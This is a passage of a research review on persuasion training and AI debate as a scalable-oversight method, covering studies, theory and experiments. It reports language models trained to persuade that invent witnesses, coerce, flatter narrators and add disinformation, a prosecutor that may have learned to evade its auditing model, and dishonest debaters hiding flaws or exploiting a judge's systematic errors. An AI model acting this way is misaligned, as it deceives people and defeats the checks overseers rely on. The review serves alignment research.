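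Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false. But on a fixed set of claims, later versions of the model accepted more as true. The models also made more errors in the prosecutor's role than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrications were a mixture of deception and honest error.

The errors outside the trial are better evidence of honest mistakes, because a model that answers "true" in the prosecutor's role may just be continuing the lie. But the test contained only fabricated claims, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" to any claim would also have appeared worse at recognising fabrications.

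After the courtroom training, both models also fabricated substantially more claims in two tasks they had not trained on, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house with known features. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient using five statements, some of them false. Both tasks still required persuasion, so we can't tell from this result whether the models also became less truthful when answering ordinary questions.

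### Which safeguards worked

The simplest safeguard was to define all 42 strategies in the prompt and forbid the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 614 games that contained no misaligned strategy. When GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, wrote the examples, the reductions were 45.1% and 16.4%.

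Most of this benefit disappeared once training rewarded belief shift alone, although the models that learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the rest. The models' written reasoning showed they could identify the forbidden strategies, but they still used those strategies in their arguments.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that the auditing model found. After 200 steps, the number of misaligned strategies had fallen by 56.7% for Qwen3-4B and 55.3% for Qwen3-8B. When training started from the GPT-5.4-mini examples, the reductions were 72.1% and 60.5%. But these models gained less persuasive power, with belief shifts growing by 31.0% and 48.5%, compared with about 76% and 132% in the original runs.

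The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because it counts each strategy only once per game, so a second invented witness adds no further penalty. The prosecutor may also have learned to evade the auditing model, which the researchers used both to set the penalty and to measure the improvement. Their human check included games by penalised models, but it covered only 30 games in total, too few to rule this out.

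Training the models to detect fabrications made them nearly perfect at it, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before, because the reward for a convincing fabrication had not changed.

Qwen3-14B, a larger prosecutor, behaved similarly, and the safeguards had similar effects when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror. But all the prosecutors were far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and no human served as a juror.

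### When a model judges its own arguments

A developer might try to avoid these problems by rewarding an argument's quality instead of its effect on a listener. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, hoping that a model that learned to argue better about moral dilemmas would also judge them better.

The study used 156 dilemmas from four classic literary works, and a logic solver checked that each involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together. Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, wrote eight answers to each prompt, arguing from an assigned ethical theory such as utilitarianism. The same model then judged which answer in every pair was better argued, comparing each pair in both orders. If reversing the order changed its preference, the comparison counted as a tie. Training rewarded the answers that won these comparisons.

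This judge did fairly well on an ordinary test of 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people. When it preferred the same argument regardless of which was shown first, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time, rising to 93.3% where the raters' preference was strongest.

The trained model became more decisive, but its moral judgement did not improve:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
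|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is hedged or indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The third row measures a form of sycophancy in which the model sides with whichever party to the dispute is narrating. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach them the easiest way, by accepting the premises in the prompt.

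To find out what the judge had rewarded, the researchers tracked 101 linguistic features of the answers. The reward favoured words of obligation, such as "must" and "should", more than any other feature, and they became much more common. Words that introduce reasons and reservations, such as "because" and "even if", became rarer. When the judge also rated separate aspects of the arguments, its overall preference followed dialectical quality (roughly, how well an argument would stand up in a discussion) most closely, then logic, then rhetoric. The judge's ratings therefore seemed to reflect sensible criteria, even though training made the answers sound more commanding.

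The judge also tended to prefer longer answers. The researchers cancelled this preference by penalising answers that were longer than the others in their group of eight. Answers still grew from 780 to 1,078 words on average, because comparing answers within a group doesn't reveal growth that the whole group shares.

The result comes from one model size, with a single run of each version. Two variants of the training produced the same split between consistency and judgement. But no run used a separate, fixed judge, so the experiment can't establish whether self-judging caused the split. Consistency was also easy to obtain without training. With four selected examples in the prompt, the original model changed its verdict in only 2.1% of cases when the options were swapped, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0%.

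### Political persuasion of real people

The courtroom and the moral tournament had only models as judges. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) measured how far AI could shift real people's views and whether it became less accurate in doing so. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, mostly with a language model that could search the web. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

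Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, they generated at least 12 replies and used the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. For open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. For models that companies had already trained extensively, it increased persuasion by only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their replies varied less, which left less to gain from choosing among them.

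Instructions had a larger effect on accuracy. The most effective of eight persuasion strategies was to give the person plenty of facts and evidence. When instructed to do this, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10 per conversation, and 78% were accurate.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

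| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

These figures imply about 0.9 inaccurate claims per conversation in the average condition and 6.6 in the most persuasive ones.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims had no positive link with persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. It seems that people responded to the amount of information, and that the models made more errors when they produced more of it. Fine-tuning on successful conversations improved accuracy by 4.89 percentage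 points, with no significant change in persuasion.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that quantity matters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across their four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. AI systems changed people's political attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. When a later experiment limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, the AI did no better than debaters who had been coached against it.

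### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience simulated by another language model. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who chose between two sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. El and Zou fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the texts that most characters preferred. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the characters' comments. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, candidate's biography or news article.

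The table gives the results of the second version on 1,024 test items per task. The third column shows how often the trained model beat the untrained one, where 50% would mean no improvement. The last column shows the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation in the sales task or disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Share of wins | Flagged texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
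| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The largest increase El and Zou report is 188.6% more disinformation, which is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% on social media. In one post about a bombing, the trained model gave the death toll as 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. Llama's disinformation on social media fell. El and Zou also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing in their summary, but these figures come from different training methods.

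The sales results don't support deception as the main reason for success. Llama's share of wins rose 5.9 points above even, while the share of its pitches flagged for disinformation rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional flagged pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would account for only about 0.3 points of the gain. The disinformation test is also crude, because it flags any number absent from the source, whether or not it is false.

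The choice of simulated audience also mattered. When El and Zou described audience members only by characteristics such as age, education and income, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaigns still increased, but disinformation in campaigns did not change on average.

In a test with 38 people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). As with the shopping assistants, skill learned on a simulated audience transferred to people. The result doesn't show that people preferred the misleading pitches, because the analysis did not separate those from the accurate ones. Nobody ran a similar test for the campaign statements or social media posts.

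### When the audience can check

How much persuasion conflicts with accuracy depends partly on how much true material supports the model's side, and none of these experiments shows that a persuasive model has to be inaccurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 3,996 Americans in total, in which language models argued for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when arguing against one. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the effects were 4.6 and 11.0 points.

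Staying accurate therefore made the model only slightly less persuasive when it argued against the theories, about nine in ten of which were false, but much less persuasive when it argued for them. This may explain why fabrication did not make political arguments more persuasive in the UK experiments, since people on both sides of most policy questions can cite true facts. A prosecutor with a weak case, like someone promoting a conspiracy theory, has fewer true facts to cite and so may gain more from fabrication.

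Persuasion also depends on whether the audience can check what it is told. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. Some advisers argued for the right answer every time, and others for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the unreliable adviser 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. The conversations alone didn't give people enough information to learn which adviser to trust.

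Feedback of this kind arrives too late to stop the first false claim. It could still change what a model learns if training rewarded the model for influencing the same listener over many conversations, because a lie the listener discovered would reduce the model's later rewards. The Old Bailey prosecutor faces no such penalty, because every trial starts with the juror's belief reset to 0.5 or 0.1.

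El and Zou also point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, and they propose training with human feedback to test this. Wei and colleagues could run a simpler test by giving their juror the evidence list and repeating the training with the same reward. The juror could then easily detect an invented witness, but might still believe a misleading account of real evidence.

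## Why was debate expected to reward truth?

The Old Bailey prosecutor could safely invent a witness because nobody in the experiment stood to gain by objecting. An opponent who had read the same evidence would gain if exposing the invention won the case. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training method. Two equally capable models receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins while the other loses.

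The models choose their own answers and may choose the same one, whereas in a courtroom or a school debate somebody has to defend the weaker side. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, would push both debaters towards telling the truth as convincingly as they could. After training, developers would need only the opening answer, because the model would have learned to give answers that withstand criticism. People can't judge every debate, so the plan also included a model that predicts their verdicts, and this reintroduces the errors of a learned score.

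The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

### Narrowing a dispute to one point

One example of a debate is about counting prime numbers. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are below 100. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count them all. The right answer is 25, but Alice, one of the debaters, says 26.

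The rules require Alice to say how many of these primes lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 26, which is the wrong total, so at least one of them is false. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half whose figure is false, and Alice must then split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 |
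| 88–99 | 3 | 2 |
| 94–99 | 2 | 1 |
| 97–99 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 99 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, and Bob wins. If Alice had said 25 and split it truthfully, the count for every range would have been right, and Bob would have lost. Her best strategy is therefore to tell the truth from the start.

The judge checked a few sums and one number. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so about 330 splits would be enough for all numbers of up to 100 digits, a range with too many primes for anyone to count one by one.

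Ordinary arguments can narrow in a similar way. In another of the paper's examples, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after each statement and been wrong. The debate stops when one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. Neither debater mentions the beaches or the price of flights, but if Bali had a worse problem than the passport, Alice would have mentioned it. The judge can therefore learn something from a single line of argument about all the arguments left out, as long as both debaters always choose their strongest reply.

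### What a quick judge can decide

To make the idea precise, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Without help, this judge can settle only the questions it can work out within that limit. If a model gives it a proposed solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, such as whether a giant sudoku can be completed. If a second model may respond, the judge can settle whether some move has no good reply. Each further turn lets it settle questions that involve one more move or reply.

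If the number of turns in a debate can grow with the length of the question, a quick judge can settle any problem in PSPACE when both debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes counting primes, perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and simulating a physical process for an astronomical number of steps. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE includes problems far harder than those a quick program can solve or check by itself.

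The proof is short because every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a game of this kind. The problem becomes whether there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on, until a quick check succeeds. Go is an informal example. A beginner can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can count the score after another champion has tried to exploit any weakness in it.

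The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It also allows a different judging program for each problem, whereas a human judge can't be reprogrammed. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy, but it does rule out the objection that a judge can never usefully reward work it could not do or check alone.

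### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The paper's one formal experiment used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, rather than language. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels that contained ink. Two players saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest player could pick pixels that looked like part of a different digit.

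| How the judge's pixels were chosen | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| By debate, where any wrong digit counts as a win for the liar | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| By debate, where the liar must commit to one wrong digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The figures show how often the judge chose the right digit. In the last row, the researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image, and the honest player had to beat every one. The requirement to commit accounted for most of the difference with four pixels and about half with six. A liar who has claimed an 8 has to keep finding pixels that fit an 8, much as Alice had to keep finding room for her extra prime. Most of the lies that still succeeded claimed that another digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that players could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest player couldn't show a blank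 spot where an 8 would have a line.

The players chose each move by searching through 10,000 simulated continuations with full access to the judge, rather than by learning to debate. The experiment therefore shows what strong play achieves, not whether training would produce it. Random pixels are also a weak comparison, because an honest player choosing pixels alone might have done better than random too. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a 2026 successor, adds a comparison with consultancy.

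The researchers also played an informal version with people, who argued in words over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel. If Alice says a spot is the cat's green eye, Bob might answer that it is a blade of grass. Alice can then point out that grass would continue above and below the spot, and Bob would need another lie to explain why it doesn't. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult once the players knew the game, though they ran no controlled test.

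### What the argument takes for granted

Debate rewards the truth only if the debaters play well. Bob had to pick the half with the false count at all seven splits. If he had once picked a half that Alice had counted correctly, she could have told the truth from then on and won with a false total. If he had guessed each time, he would have caught her in only one game out of 128. For this reason, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists "exploration guarantees", meaning some assurance that training finds the strong arguments, as something debate still needs. Irving and colleagues also worried that training could go in circles, because once both models had become honest, they might lose the ability to answer a lie and be beaten by the next one.

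The debaters' interests must stay opposed. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that if developers reward both models whenever both answers look good, each gains by not pointing out the other's mistakes. A losing debater may also deliberately complicate the discussion so that a confused judge might decide more or less at random.

The dispute also has to end in something the judge can verify. Irving and colleagues give the example that debate is useless for settling how a tossed coin landed if nobody ever uncovers it. For the same reason, a defence counsel might have helped the Old Bailey juror very little. The defence could have said that the witness didn't exist, but without the evidence list the juror couldn't have checked which model was right.

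### Errors that nobody can locate

Bob beat Alice because he could count the primes in each half. In harder cases he may know that she is wrong without being able to say where. In 2020 Beth Barnes called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. According to *Cognitive Science*, a 2025 research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, earlier OpenAI studies with human debaters had shown that a dishonest debater could win either by using ambiguous language or by making an argument whose flaw is hard to find. Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed to deal with the ambiguity by cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate.

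Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the candidates for its smaller factor into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob knows the number isn't prime from a quick test that doesn't find the factors. But the judge understands only division, so Bob has to name the false claim. To do that he would have to find the factor, which can take vastly longer. If he guesses, he almost certainly attacks a true claim and loses.

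Alice doesn't need to know where the factor is either, so she can make her argument without doing the work needed to refute it. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the general strategy as hiding the flaw in a subclaim that is easy to produce but extremely hard, or even impossible in practice, to refute.

The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he insists that there is a mistake somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a correct argument that some other number is prime, and the two arguments would look alike to the judge. Irving and colleagues had allowed debaters to argue that a question can't be settled in the time available, but they saw that debate becomes useless if this argument always wins.

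### Making honesty affordable

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that Bob has to determine which of Alice's subproblems is flawed, and that this may be much harder than it was for Alice to create them. The 2018 theorem avoids this difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debate protocols in which the number of steps the honest debater needs grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, even if the dishonest debater can use exponentially many. For example, Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation whose steps are fixed in advance. Bob does the same calculation and points to the first step where his result differs, and the judge checks only that step. Bob's work depends on the length of the calculation, however much effort Alice puts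 into deceiving the judge. The paper also covers systems that behave partly at random, which the 2018 method for checking simulations could not handle.

This helps only if there is a list of steps of manageable length. Alice's argument about the million ranges has no list that short, because checking it would mean searching every range. A question such as whether a new drug is worth taking has no agreed list of steps at all.

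*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a form of debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks the subclaim where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough to check. The prover gains by showing that the estimator's probabilities were wrong.

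In the factor example, the estimator could give each of the million ranges a 99.9999% chance of containing no factor. It could still reject the claim that the number is prime, because at those odds it would expect one of the million claims to be false. To gain an advantage, Alice would have to know which ranges the estimator has misjudged, but she doesn't know where the factor is.

An honest prover can run into the same obstacle. If the number is prime, every range should get a probability of 100%, but the difference from 99.9999% is too small to benefit the prover. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities don't drastically change the verdict on the main claim. This excludes an argument that fails if any one of a million steps fails.

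Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an argument more stable by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence for each subclaim. If eleven sources are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time, but only 80% of the time if all eleven copied the same report. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* quotes Brown-Cohen and colleagues as accepting that their protocol can't verify independence. Its author argues that a prover could supply evidence that passes every available check for independence but is still correlated enough to remove the safety margin. The author doesn't work on debate and posted the analysis for specialists to check, so the construction may be less fragile than the post suggests.

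*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* finds a similar limit in a different way. In its protocol, Bob only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to sample subproblems that matter to the outcome, without judging which ones are wrong. If a false conclusion requires a tenth of the subclaims to be false, he will find a false one in about ten tries, but if one in a million is enough, he is very unlikely to find it by sampling. The paper proves that fractional block sensitivity, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to false subclaims, determines exactly which problems such debates can settle efficiently. The proof of the limit treats human judgement as a black box that the debaters can only query, so better protocols might exist for a judge whose workings they can examine.

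### A first attempt to train the prover and estimator

A guarantee about ideal players doesn't ensure that training will produce them. Guan and Hou, of Harvard, made the first attempt to test this for prover–estimator debate and presented it at a 2026 symposium of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. They took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and the estimator started as copies of a very small open model, Llama-3.2-1B, and they later tried versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Stronger commercial models did the final checking.

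Guan and Hou trained the estimator on its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it assigns to a claim and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). An estimator that always assigns 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for subclaims that led to correct answers.

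Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly improved. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%, even though it had access to the passage. The provers often wrote subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The smallest prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model barely changed.

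Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't reliably translate into something gradient-based training can learn, and that this failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. Their experiment can't separate structural causes from scale, because they updated the prover only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times in 100 iterations. They also list small models, shallow debates and noisy checking as limitations. They write that the models came to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover that hardly changed can't have learned to do so. They built no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the protocol's defence against obfuscation remains untested.

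The result is still a reason for caution about assuming near-optimal play. The theory needs an estimator whose probabilities are already good, and producing one was the first part of the training to fail. Guan and Hou don't think their result refutes the protocol. They suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then training it against a prover that is also learning.

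### When the judge's errors follow a pattern

All these protocols rely on the judge to assess a simple final claim correctly. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly rejects one simple true claim in a thousand. Alice has a correct argument with a million steps, and Bob chooses which step the judge examines. If the judge's errors are random, Bob's choice makes no difference, and he wins one time in a thousand. If the judge always rejects the same kinds of claim, about a thousand of Alice's steps are open to attack, and Bob needs to know only one of them. Training against this judge rewards him for learning which steps these are. Longer arguments, where debate is expected to help most, give a dishonest opponent more steps to choose from.

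Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata address this danger in a 2026 theoretical paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. The paper shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Voudouris, Witte and Akata call urgently for solutions and suggest that juries of diverse judges might reduce the risk.

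Irving and colleagues had raised a version of the problem in 2018. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which is called belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both models accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues inferred from their theorem that, above some level of judging ability, only the models' own abilities limit debate, but they didn't know whether people reach that level.

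Under the rules of debate, judges should also award the win to a debater who exposes one flaw in an opponent's case, even if the opponent's other points go unanswered. This is unnatural for judges, but without the rule a debate would have to follow every branch of the argument and would no longer be short. A judge who has heard one moving argument and one misleading one may still believe the moving one. Many real cases also combine several weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the stated confidence was too high, but they expected people to find such debates hard to judge.

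In 2019, Irving and Amanda Askell called for help with these questions in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. In August 2025, while at the UK AI Security Institute, Irving published a new call for cognitive scientists to study the systematic errors of human judges. UK AISI lists several sources of these errors, including limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It asks whether training signals improve if developers give more weight to judges who are confident, or to those whose confidence has proved accurate, and whether spending more time on each verdict is worth getting fewer verdicts. UK AISI also notes that people without expertise can judge how trustworthy a human expert is from surface features such as tone and crispness, and asks whether AI systems give similar signals.

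The call also asks researchers to test the protocols on people, using human debaters where models aren't yet good enough. It proposes such a trial for prover–estimator debate and a new test of cross-examination, which more recent human experiments have left out. It also asks how much human verdicts change when the material changes slightly. If rewording a simple claim is enough to reverse a judge's answer, a debater can win by choosing the wording.

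## Do judges reach the truth when both sides are persuasive?

Researchers can test a judge without training any debaters. They assign two debaters opposite answers, show the judge the transcript, and compare the verdict with an answer key. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. By contrast, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that debate helped judges more than consultancy did when human debaters could read the passage but the judge could not.

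In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, and each came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two models defended one answer each for three rounds. Software marked every quotation that matched the story, and the judge was told to trust only those. Consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time and could write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge read up to 900 words in both formats.

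| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5% accuracy, so debate closed more than half of the gap between that judge and one that knew nothing about the story.

The researchers trained and selected 21 human judges from a group of 30. Letting the judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy. When the researchers counted only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, which covered 65% of the questions, accuracy rose to 94%. Judges most often erred because the model defending the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

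### Persuasion helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were by using several models and applying best-of-n, in which another model picked the draft most likely to persuade the judge. That model had not read the story either. They then ran a tournament between 20 versions of the debaters and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. As with a reward model's scores, only the difference between two ratings matters, and it gives the chance that one version beats the other.

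Each version of the debater got one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The rating for right answers was higher, and the gap grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. When a model debates a copy of itself, this gap determines how often the judge picks the right answer, which is 64% of the time with a gap of 100 points and about 76% with a gap of 200.

Consultants showed the opposite pattern. Best-of-n made them more persuasive mainly when they defended wrong answers, so the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers, so they have more room to improve on wrong ones.

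This result is the main empirical argument for debate. Both set-ups selected for the judge's approval, but only the one with an opponent moved the judge towards the truth. But the optimisation pressure was mild. Choosing the best of 16 drafts corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.8 per argument, far less than long training can produce. Earlier training had also inclined the debaters to be honest. Finally, the result depends on the marked quotations. Without them, Khan and colleagues point out, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

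### How much of the difference came from a credulous judge?

The comparison with consultancy has a weakness, because the consultant is right exactly half the time. The judge's accuracy is therefore

accuracy = ½ × [P(accept | right) + 1 − P(accept | wrong)]

A judge who accepts every consultant's answer scores 50%, because half the consultants argue for the wrong one. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that GPT-4-Turbo, which Khan and colleagues had also used as a judge, agreed with consultants 72% of the time before any consultant had been optimised. At that rate, it could not have scored above 78% even if it had accepted every right answer. As consultants become more persuasive and the judge accepts more of their answers, accuracy must fall towards 50%. Debate can't fail this way, because the judge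 must reject one of the two answers however persuasive both sides are.

So arithmetic explains part of the contrast, but probably not all of it. The model judge in the earlier study scored 54% with consultancy, far below 78%. If it also agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, it would have accepted about 76% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, so it could hardly tell them apart.

Arnesen and colleagues made the comparison fairer by fine-tuning a GPT-4-Turbo judge on human verdicts from the two earlier studies, so that its confidence matched how often it was right. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, arguing about the same kind of hidden story. The researchers trained them with direct preference optimisation, which takes two speeches for the same side and makes the one the judge scored higher more probable. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters got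 better at winning, but did not rise as consultants got better at persuading.

The researchers also tried "double consultancy", in which two consultants argue for different answers without seeing each other's case, and the judge reads both cases side by side. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so much of the benefit of debate seems to come from hearing a case for both answers rather than from the replies. But double consultancy did not become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. That comparison slightly favours debate, because the consultants had been optimised to argue alone, not to win a side-by-side comparison.

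### When the judge can already see the evidence

A debater who can read a story hidden from the judge can help just by finding the decisive sentence. A judge assessing a long proof needs different help, because every line is already visible and the difficulty is knowing which one is wrong.

Before its work on debate training, Kenton's team tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). The tasks covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, as well as stories hidden from the judge. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but when no text was hidden, it did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone. The paper offers some evidence that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more capable. It also suggests that judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for models trained mostly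 to answer questions directly.

Elasky and Nakasako reported worse results on coding and reasoning tasks in a February 2026 forum post. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and showing the judge only the answers worked as well as either method or better. When both debaters were wrong, the judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and the debate transcripts strengthened this tendency. Both debaters can't be wrong in the story experiments, because one of the two answers is always right.

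Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a different format in their next study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A proposer wrote its own solution, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. The judge, a weaker model, could see the whole problem and had to rule the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

The judge's score was its macro-F1, the average of its F1 for approvals and its F1 for rejections. F1 for approvals combines the share of approved solutions that are right with the share of right solutions that the judge approves. F1 for rejections combines the matching shares for rejected and wrong solutions. If 60% of the solutions are right, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 0.375, because its F1 for rejections is zero.

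The table shows how much debate raised macro-F1 compared with consultancy. The last column shows how often the judge had checked the solution for itself, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the correct verdict.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain (points) | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
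| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
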